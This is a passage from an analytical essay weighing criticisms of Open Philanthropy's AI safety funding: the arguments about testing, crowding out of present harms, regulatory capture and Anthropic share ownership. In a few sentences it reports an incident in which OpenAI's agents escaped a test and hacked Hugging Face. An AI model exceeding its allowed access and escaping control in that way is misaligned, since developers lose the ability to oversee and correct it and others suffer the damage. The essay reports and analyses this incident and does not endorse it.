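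Longtermist beliefs explain less about the AI race since ChatGPT. *Artificial Power*, a 2025 report from the AI Now Institute that is also critical of the industry, argues that AI is about the concentration of power in large technology companies. It lists Microsoft as OpenAI's backer, and Amazon and Google as Anthropic's. Those companies have commercial reasons to invest and would presumably keep investing even if every longtermist changed their mind. Torres's later reference entry, *TESCREAL*, still traces the race to the seven ideologies.

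### Systems that nobody can fully test

The argument about testing is the best part of the paper, and Brennan's reply does not address it. An engineer can test a program that detects crop disease by giving it photographs of healthy and diseased leaves and counting its mistakes. But nobody can list every task to test for a system that is supposed to do anything. Gebru and Torres cite Galactica, a model that Meta advertised as able to summarise academic papers, solve maths problems "and more". Meta withdrew the public demo after three days because users had got it to write authoritative-sounding nonsense on subjects from crushed glass to antisemitism.

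Some researchers who worry about extinction have reached a similar view. In *Science*, Cohen, Kolt and Bengio recommended that governments plan for AI systems that nobody can safely test. Yoshua Bengio is a pioneer of modern AI, and Gebru has compared his alarm about extinction to religion. The position paper *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), which cites Gebru and Torres, also argues that the field should give up AGI as its guiding aim.

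Gebru and Torres want researchers to build only tools with defined jobs, whereas Open Philanthropy funds tests of general systems, such as the hacking test Cybench. Such a test can show that a model has one dangerous skill, but not that it has no others. In a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Anuja Jaiswal (2025) quotes their complaint that companies working towards AGI get to describe themselves as "AI safety" organisations while "creating unsafe products". On this view, funding partial tests helps these companies look responsible.

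That could be true, but companies now sell general systems to over a billion people, and ending the tests would leave the public knowing less about what those systems can do. The disagreement therefore depends on whether the companies would have moved more slowly without a respectable safety movement around them. Anthropic's founders came out of that movement, which supports Gebru and Torres's argument, though the size of Microsoft's investment is evidence against it.

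Critics in 2023 also dismissed the dangers that Open Philanthropy worried about as speculative science fiction. That position has been much harder to defend since OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. The incident is poor evidence about whether AI will ever cause human extinction, but it showed that a developer can lose control of its own agents, and Karnofsky had put accidents with advanced AI near the top of his list of concerns ten years earlier. Gebru and Torres could also cite the incident, because the system escaped from a test, which illustrates their point about testing.

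### Whether extinction crowds out present harms

A critic can believe that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms without holding any view about eugenics or AGI. Deborah Raji told Politico in 2023 that the emphasis on extinction would lead to policies that were "fundamentally inappropriate". Suresh Venkatasubramanian's worry about Congress's "one shot" is a version of the same complaint. Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, gave critics grounds for this complaint when an interviewer asked him about harms such as biometric surveillance. He answered that "once we're all extinct" the other issues "cease to even matter".

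Concern about extinction crowds out work on present harms only if it draws away money, researchers or public attention that this work had or would otherwise have received. Ranking extinction as the greater danger doesn't by itself have that effect.

Philanthropic spending shows little sign of this. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* reports that by 2017 an initiative on the ethics and governance of AI had raised $26 million from the Omidyar Network, the Knight and Hewlett foundations and Reid Hoffman, close to the amount Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI that year. AI safety has since received far more, but largely from donors who had never planned to fund work on bias. If Moskovitz and Tuna had ignored AI, their money would more likely have gone to malaria prevention or farm animal welfare.

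Gebru and Torres also cite Lesan, a start-up that translates Ethiopian languages. Its chief technology officer said that investors walked away because they thought OpenAI and Meta had made the company obsolete, although the big models perform poorly in those languages. This is a case of crowding out, but the cause was the investors' faith in general-purpose AI, which safety grants could have encouraged only indirectly.

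*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) describes how the AI safety community grew. It treats the community as an "epistemic culture", roughly a group with its own ways of producing knowledge and deciding what counts as knowledge, and traces its ideas through online forums, career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers and prize competitions. A donor can pay for all of these, so the study helps show how funding could influence which problems a generation of researchers considers important. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* likewise describes a field that built its own intellectual world outside the universities. But Ahmed and colleagues chose to study one community in depth, so they can't show whether another community shrank.

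In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) comes closer to testing this charge. Silva used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten large AI conferences by title and abstract. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, or from 0.5% to 6.4% of the total. Ethics papers nearly quadrupled over the same period, from 318 to 1,213, and stayed at about 5–7% of the total, which is hard to reconcile with the strong form of the charge. At the technical conferences alone, though, the share of ethics papers fell to 4.2% in 2025, so something may have displaced ethics research there.

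It isn't clear that fear of extinction was the cause. About 72% of the safety papers were on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its flaws) or training models to behave as intended, all of which a company selling chatbots would want anyway. Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers were mainly about biological weapons, deceptive AI, dangerous capabilities or controlling untrustworthy models. Silva also didn't trace who paid for any of the research.

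Public concern about AI catastrophe doesn't seem to reduce concern about present harms either. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi report survey experiments with more than 10,000 people. Reading headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about the harm AI does now. This doesn't rule out Venkatasubramanian's fear about Congress, because a lawmaker with time for one AI bill has to choose which harms to address, while someone answering a survey can worry about both.

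Open Philanthropy replies that the two kinds of work help each other. Tuna has said that the biases of present AI foreshadow later risks. Her staff have compared the dispute to climate change, where nobody thinks worrying about rising seas distracts from storms. They argue that bias comes partly from the difficulty of making AI behave as its designers intend, and that the same difficulty could lead to much worse harm.

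This answer works well for bias but poorly for surveillance or labour. A face recognition system can do exactly what the police intended and still hurt people. Kenyan workers earned as little as $1.32 an hour labelling descriptions of sexual abuse and violence for filters meant to make OpenAI's product safer. Silva also cites several papers that found that tools for removing toxic language disadvantage speakers of African American English.

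In principle, AI safety could include all of this. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) find in *What Is AI Safety?* that counting every project to reduce harm from AI as part of the field, though appealing, conflicts with how safety researchers and organisations talk. Published safety research also has a narrower focus. Only 11% of the safety papers in Silva's sample mentioned harm to people or social groups in their abstracts, compared with 78% of the ethics papers, and 8 of the 2,182 mentioned race. Part of the gap exists because Silva defined safety narrowly and assigned most work on social bias to ethics. But the leading AI companies use a similarly narrow definition in the frameworks they use to decide when a model is too dangerous to release, and most of those frameworks have no threshold for discrimination. Silva found two exceptions, at Nvidia and Cohere.

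## The argument that the money buys policy and serves AI companies

Raji and Sacks both suspect regulatory capture, in which rules or regulators come to serve the firms they ought to restrain. The argument against Open Philanthropy has four premises: its grants place people in government and think tanks; these people promote rules such as licences for building advanced AI; the rules favour large AI companies; and the funder gains when those companies do. The evidence for the first two is good. The third depends on how a rule is written and the fourth on what counts as a gain, which critics often leave vague.

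### Fellows and think tanks

Most of what the public knows about the placements comes from Politico's October 2023 investigation, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. It reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that Open Philanthropy "effectively created" in 2022 and gave nearly $3 million for its first cohort. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, relied on three senators for AI legislation, each of whom had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted to license AI companies, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI.

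Think tanks received much more. RAND got over $15 million in 2023, including $5.5 million for research on AI risk and $10 million for biosecurity. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) got $97 million between 2019 and 2021, almost all of its funding. Jason Matheny founded CSET, advised the Biden White House and then became head of RAND. In September 2023 he also joined Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors.

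Horizon went on to receive more than the initial $3 million. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, wouldn't give Politico an updated total, which he said was "in flux". GrantExec's *Good Ventures Foundation*, an extract from the foundation's tax return, lists $11.84 million for Horizon in a single year, apparently the one ending in June 2023.

Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, told Politico that the fellowship does not pursue particular policies, screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risk or send fellows to chosen offices. But Politico found an August 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said the programme would consider candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks". Open Philanthropy also said there that it valued "ideological diversity" and didn't expect candidates to hold any particular worldview. Zwetsloot's denial could still be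 accurate, since someone can be interested in catastrophic risks without thinking them likely. However, a programme that looks for people with this interest will attract many who are worried about those risks, even if nobody asks what they believe.

Outside groups have long paid for fellows in Congress, and federal law allows it. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight argued that such fellows should stay away from issues on which their funder wants particular policies. David Skaggs, a former congressman who chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, asked for "full disclosure" of where fellows come from. Disclosure seems like the least Horizon could offer, even if no one has bad motives. Zwetsloot answered that Congress has too few experts of its own and needs them partly to avoid "being overpowered by corporate lobbying". This is a good reason to have fellows,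 but it doesn't explain why one donor should pay for so many of them.

Senator Ted Cruz also made this charge in 2024. In a letter released by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), he cited Politico and argued that Biden's executive order on AI would "protect powerful and established AI companies". That September he asked Matheny to explain RAND's part in drafting the order, according to the Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role* (2024).

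A later case shows how hard it is to infer a donor's influence from its connections. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reported that Matheny had brought Benjamin Buchanan from CSET to the White House, where Buchanan helped design limits on selling advanced chips to China. Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep the limits. But Anthropic was a new start-up when Buchanan took the job, and there are obvious national security reasons for such limits. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and the federal government reimbursed the university every month, so Open Philanthropy wasn't covering the cost. Buchanan said he "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff".

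### Whether the rules help large companies

People backed by Open Philanthropy did promote licensing. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a RAND researcher, emailed several people at the Omidyar Network a detailed plan for licences that would "constrain the proliferation" of advanced AI. He said he had shared the plan with about 40 congressional staffers, and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND told Politico that Alstott wanted the plan kept private because it wasn't final, and that no funder can influence RAND's conclusions. Matheny also recommended licensing to Congress, as did Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, whose work Open Philanthropy had supported with a 2020 grant.

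The grants may not have changed any of these people's minds, because a funder worried about advanced AI is likely to choose researchers who share that worry. But they gave one side of the argument more staff and time. Raji complained to Politico that the network was "much more coordinated" than the loose alliance of civil rights groups trying to get Congress to deal with present harms.

Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the AI policy grants, describes a less coordinated operation, in which his team spends almost no time advocating particular policies and its grantees often disagree, sometimes pushing for nearly opposite rules. He has also written that the leading AI companies take inadequate precautions, and that some grantees support rules which almost all of those companies oppose. Muehlhauser is not a neutral source, but a funder trying to please the companies would probably not write this.

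The companies didn't agree on licensing either. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked Congress for licensing in 2023, but Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, opposed it that June because it "looks like picking winners". Clark's position is hard to reconcile with the capture argument, since Anthropic was the AI company in which Moskovitz owned shares.

Levine told Politico that rules for the most advanced models would create "unique hurdles and costs" for companies with vast resources. He argued that start-ups would benefit because they build less dangerous systems and wouldn't have to comply. Suresh Venkatasubramanian thought that limits on who may work on risky AI would instead put today's leading companies in the best position.

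Whether licensing would protect large AI companies from competition depends on the rule. Suppose a licence costs $5 million in tests and lawyers. A company with billions in revenue would barely notice the cost, while a start-up with $20 million in the bank would spend a quarter of its money before selling anything. Levine is right that most start-ups would never need the licence, but the few trying to catch up with OpenAI would need it just as they became serious competitors, and they are the ones that matter for Raji's worry about monopoly.

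New York's RAISE Act avoids most of this problem. Its duties, such as publishing a safety plan and reporting serious incidents, apply only to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. A start-up with less revenue would have no duties under the act, even if it built a model as powerful as OpenAI's. Levine's claim therefore fits this law much better than the licensing plans of 2023, which never became federal law. Compliance is also cheap for a company above the threshold, so the act probably doesn't hold the leading companies back much. The RAISE Act is poor evidence that safety rules protect large companies from small ones, though a critic could still fear that lawmakers will add heavier duties or lower the threshold.

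### Baptists, bootleggers and the White House

*Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023) gave the best-known accelerationist version of the argument. It used an economists' model named after two groups that wanted to ban alcohol in the United States in the 1920s. The "Baptists" sincerely believed that drink was ruining society, while the "bootleggers" made fortunes selling it illegally once the ban removed their lawful competitors. Andreessen sees people who truly believe in existential risk as the Baptists of AI. He sees the bootleggers as chief executives who would make more money if regulation created a "cartel of government-blessed AI vendors" and shut out start-ups and free, open-source models. He thinks the bootleggers usually win, and cites the banking reforms of 2010, after which the largest American banks grew even larger.

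The model is useful because it doesn't require the Baptists to be lying or mistaken. A researcher could be right about the danger and still help Altman get a law that suits OpenAI. Andreessen then stretches the model by arguing that anyone who receives a salary or grant "to foster AI panic" is probably a bootlegger too. He describes a whole profession of safety experts, risk researchers and AI ethicists who "are paid to be doomers", a group that would include many of Open Philanthropy's critics in AI ethics.

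A chief executive profits from a rule that keeps competitors out, but a researcher on a grant needs people to stay interested in the danger and would be just as well off under a rule that ruined OpenAI. That isn't regulatory capture, even if it leads to exaggeration. Some of the examples in Andreessen's essay are also weak. The scholar Alan Jacobs noted that its link for people whom universities pay "to attack AI" leads to a Stanford project that reported many benefits of AI as well as some causes for concern.

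Andreessen also has money at stake. His firm backed 18 AI start-ups in 2022 and at least 10 more in 2023, according to TIME, and strict rules could hurt those investments. He concedes in the essay that it isn't enough to "impugn their motives", and that standard reasonably applies to him too.

In October 2025, David Sacks, by then a White House adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to capture its regulators and blamed it for the rush of state AI bills. His government role gave the accusation more weight than an investor's essay would have.

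The attacks became much broader in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Coxon wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were both "gambling with our lives" (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*). Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also issued warnings that month. Trump responded by telling the head of the chipmaker Nvidia that AI would not take over and that "the whole thing is a hoax". The Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and one of its under secretaries, Emil Michael, called the ideology behind AI safety "pretty dystopian". In *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, Scribner (2026) connected the attacks to Open Philanthropy through its old grant to OpenAI, but noted that neither Dario nor Daniela Amodei has identified as an effective altruist.

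Coxon's resignation doesn't fit the capture argument easily, because an employee who leaves Anthropic and tells the public that it is endangering them isn't helping its shareholders. The administration also had its own reasons to dismiss such warnings. According to Forlini (2026), in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, the administration feared losing ground to China and feared that a slowdown would hurt the stock market. If the attacks were meant to calm the public, they don't seem to have worked. Forlini cited a poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity.

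Some of these critics also portray the funder as an enemy of technological progress, which its other grants make hard to believe. Open Philanthropy has long funded scientific research and new medicines. Alexander Berger told Smith that Coefficient Giving is still investing in AI for preventing and treating disease, a field where it now compares notes with the OpenAI Foundation. Muehlhauser has written that his colleagues are generally "big fans" of technological progress, except for a few very dangerous technologies such as nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and superhuman AI. An accelerationist can reasonably object that superhuman AI is the exception that matters most, but that disagreement is about how dangerous the technology is and has little to do with the funder's general attitude to progress.

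### Good Ventures' Anthropic shares

The newest form of the charge concerns money Moskovitz already has. In a September 2026 thread on X, the commentator Kevin Bass (2026) called for a congressional investigation into what he described as a "regulatory capture machine". He wrote that Good Ventures holds Anthropic shares whose value rose from $500 million in early 2025 to more than $7.7 billion about 16 months later. Good Ventures pays for much of the AI safety movement, including groups that fund METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and the Tarbell Center, which places journalists in newsrooms. Bass concluded that METR can't judge Anthropic independently because its funding depends on the company's success. The Washington Examiner made a similar accusation three days later in Crozier (2026), *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*.

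Press reports partly confirm the basic facts. Jacobine (2026), in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*, reproduced the opening of a New York Times article published on 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading. Moskovitz and Cari Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into a non-profit in early 2025 so that they wouldn't personally profit from selling it. Levine, speaking for the couple, said the stake would now be worth billions but declined to name the non-profit. The Washington Examiner had earlier reported that the stake was worth roughly $500 million when they moved it, which matches Bass's starting figure.

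Bass's claim that Anthropic stock is "the majority" of the portfolio is plausible but unproven, and tax filings can't yet settle it. The latest filing listed in ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation* covers the year to June 2024, before the transfer, and gives total assets of $7.94 billion. If Good Ventures did receive the shares and its other assets kept their value, $7.7 billion of Anthropic stock would make up just under half of the total.

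The same filing contradicts his more dramatic claim that the movement would be crippled or die if Anthropic failed. Good Ventures had almost $8 billion before it could have received any of these shares, enough to cover about four years of Coefficient Giving's spending at the 2026 rate. If Anthropic collapsed, grants would shrink, which creates a real conflict of interest, but most grantees would survive.

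Moskovitz's decision to give up the profits answers the accusation of personal greed, and ProPublica's listing shows that he and Tuna take no pay from the foundation. But Bass's argument doesn't depend on personal gain. The conflict remains because a richer foundation can pay for more researchers and advocates and so has more influence over policy.

It is less clear whether the conflict would push METR to play down the dangers of Anthropic's models, to protect the company's share price, or to exaggerate them, to increase fear and win stricter regulation. Bass accuses the network of both, and he presents Coxon, who attacked Anthropic, as a product of its "feedback loop". When praise and criticism of Anthropic both count as evidence for the theory, it is hard to see what would count against it. Bass also writes that the evaluator is "on Anthropic's payroll", though by his own account the money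 passes through Good Ventures and at least one other organisation before reaching METR.

Redwood Research is a clearer case because Coefficient Giving funds it directly. Its chief scientist and two METR researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating the Hugging Face hack, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. The couple who funded most of Redwood's grant had invested in OpenAI's main competitor, so here a harsh report could have helped their investment. OpenAI chose the investigators itself, and there is no sign that the shares affected the findings. But readers of such a report should know about the shares, so Levine's refusal to name the non-profit that holds them is the weakest part of the couple's defence.

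Moskovitz has publicly argued against Anthropic's interest in growing quickly. He told the Times that he and Tuna had invested "to promote safety, not racing", and that Anthropic and every other leading company should slow down. Investors in a fast-growing company don't usually ask for a slowdown, though a suspicious reader might answer that slowing everyone would protect whoever is ahead. By late November, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) was reporting an "acrimonious split" between the company and the safety movement.

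The conflict could soon grow. Anthropic ended its first day of trading worth $1.75 trillion. Its seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offering price, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). This is more than 14 times Bass's estimate for the Moskovitz stake. Even a small part of it would make AI safety groups much more dependent on Anthropic's success. TNW also pointed out that if AI shares crashed, the money for independent testing would shrink just when the companies might be most tempted to cut corners.

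Berger defends the funding by arguing that somebody outside the companies has to do this work. He told Smith that "you don't necessarily want them regulating themselves", and that government AI safety institutes have struggled to keep their staff. That justifies philanthropic funding of safety tests until governments can take over, but it doesn't require the funder to own shares in a company whose models its grantees may test. Now that those shares trade publicly, the non-profit could sell them as soon as any restrictions allow and put the proceeds into something unrelated to AI.

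### Private money in a democracy

Even if Moskovitz owned no shares in any AI company, his money would give him more say over AI policy than an ordinary voter has. Berger debated this problem in July 2026 with Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford who has written a book on philanthropy and democracy. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* records the debate and discloses that the magazine receives money from Coefficient Giving. Reich also has a connection to the funder, since he sat on GiveWell's board when it spun out Open Philanthropy.

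Reich defined big philanthropy as "the direction of private assets toward public influence". He argued that such power deserves scrutiny, and that the danger of plutocracy grows the more a donor tries to change public policy. He gave the example of Bill Gates, who saw a documentary about a school curriculum while exercising and decided to try the curriculum in the United States. Reich said he also has ideas about education when he exercises, but lacks the money to act on them. He thinks philanthropy can still serve democracy if donors pay for long experiments and then ask elected governments to adopt the ones that work.

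Berger sees a billionaire's giving as broadly similar to anyone else's. He argued that people give according to their own idea of a good world and shouldn't need the public's permission. He added that governments and markets neglect people without votes or money. Children who need a malaria vaccine can't vote in American elections, and people who would move to a city if it built more homes can't vote in its council elections.

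Berger's reasoning is a strong defence of malaria research but a weaker one of AI policy grants, because Americans who fear an AI catastrophe can vote, and the September poll suggests there are a lot of them. His reasoning does extend to people in other countries and to future generations, who would live with the results of American AI policy without having a say in it.

Research at RAND or Redwood can be the kind of experiment Reich approves of, if the researchers publish it and legislators are free to ignore it. Alstott's licensing plan falls short of Reich's standard because it reached 40 congressional staffers while the public couldn't read it. Horizon is a harder case because its fellows work in the offices that have to judge the proposals, so the same donor may be helping both to make proposals and to evaluate them. The senators still decide, as their spokespeople told Politico, but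 they often rely on the fellows to tell them what the technology can do.

Reich nevertheless advised people with new AI fortunes to consider giving through Coefficient Giving. Most of them want to give effectively, spend the money within their lifetimes and avoid hiring a large staff, and he thinks it is hard to do all of that alone. If many of them take his advice, Coefficient Giving will depend less on Moskovitz and Tuna, but its choices will have even more influence over AI policy.
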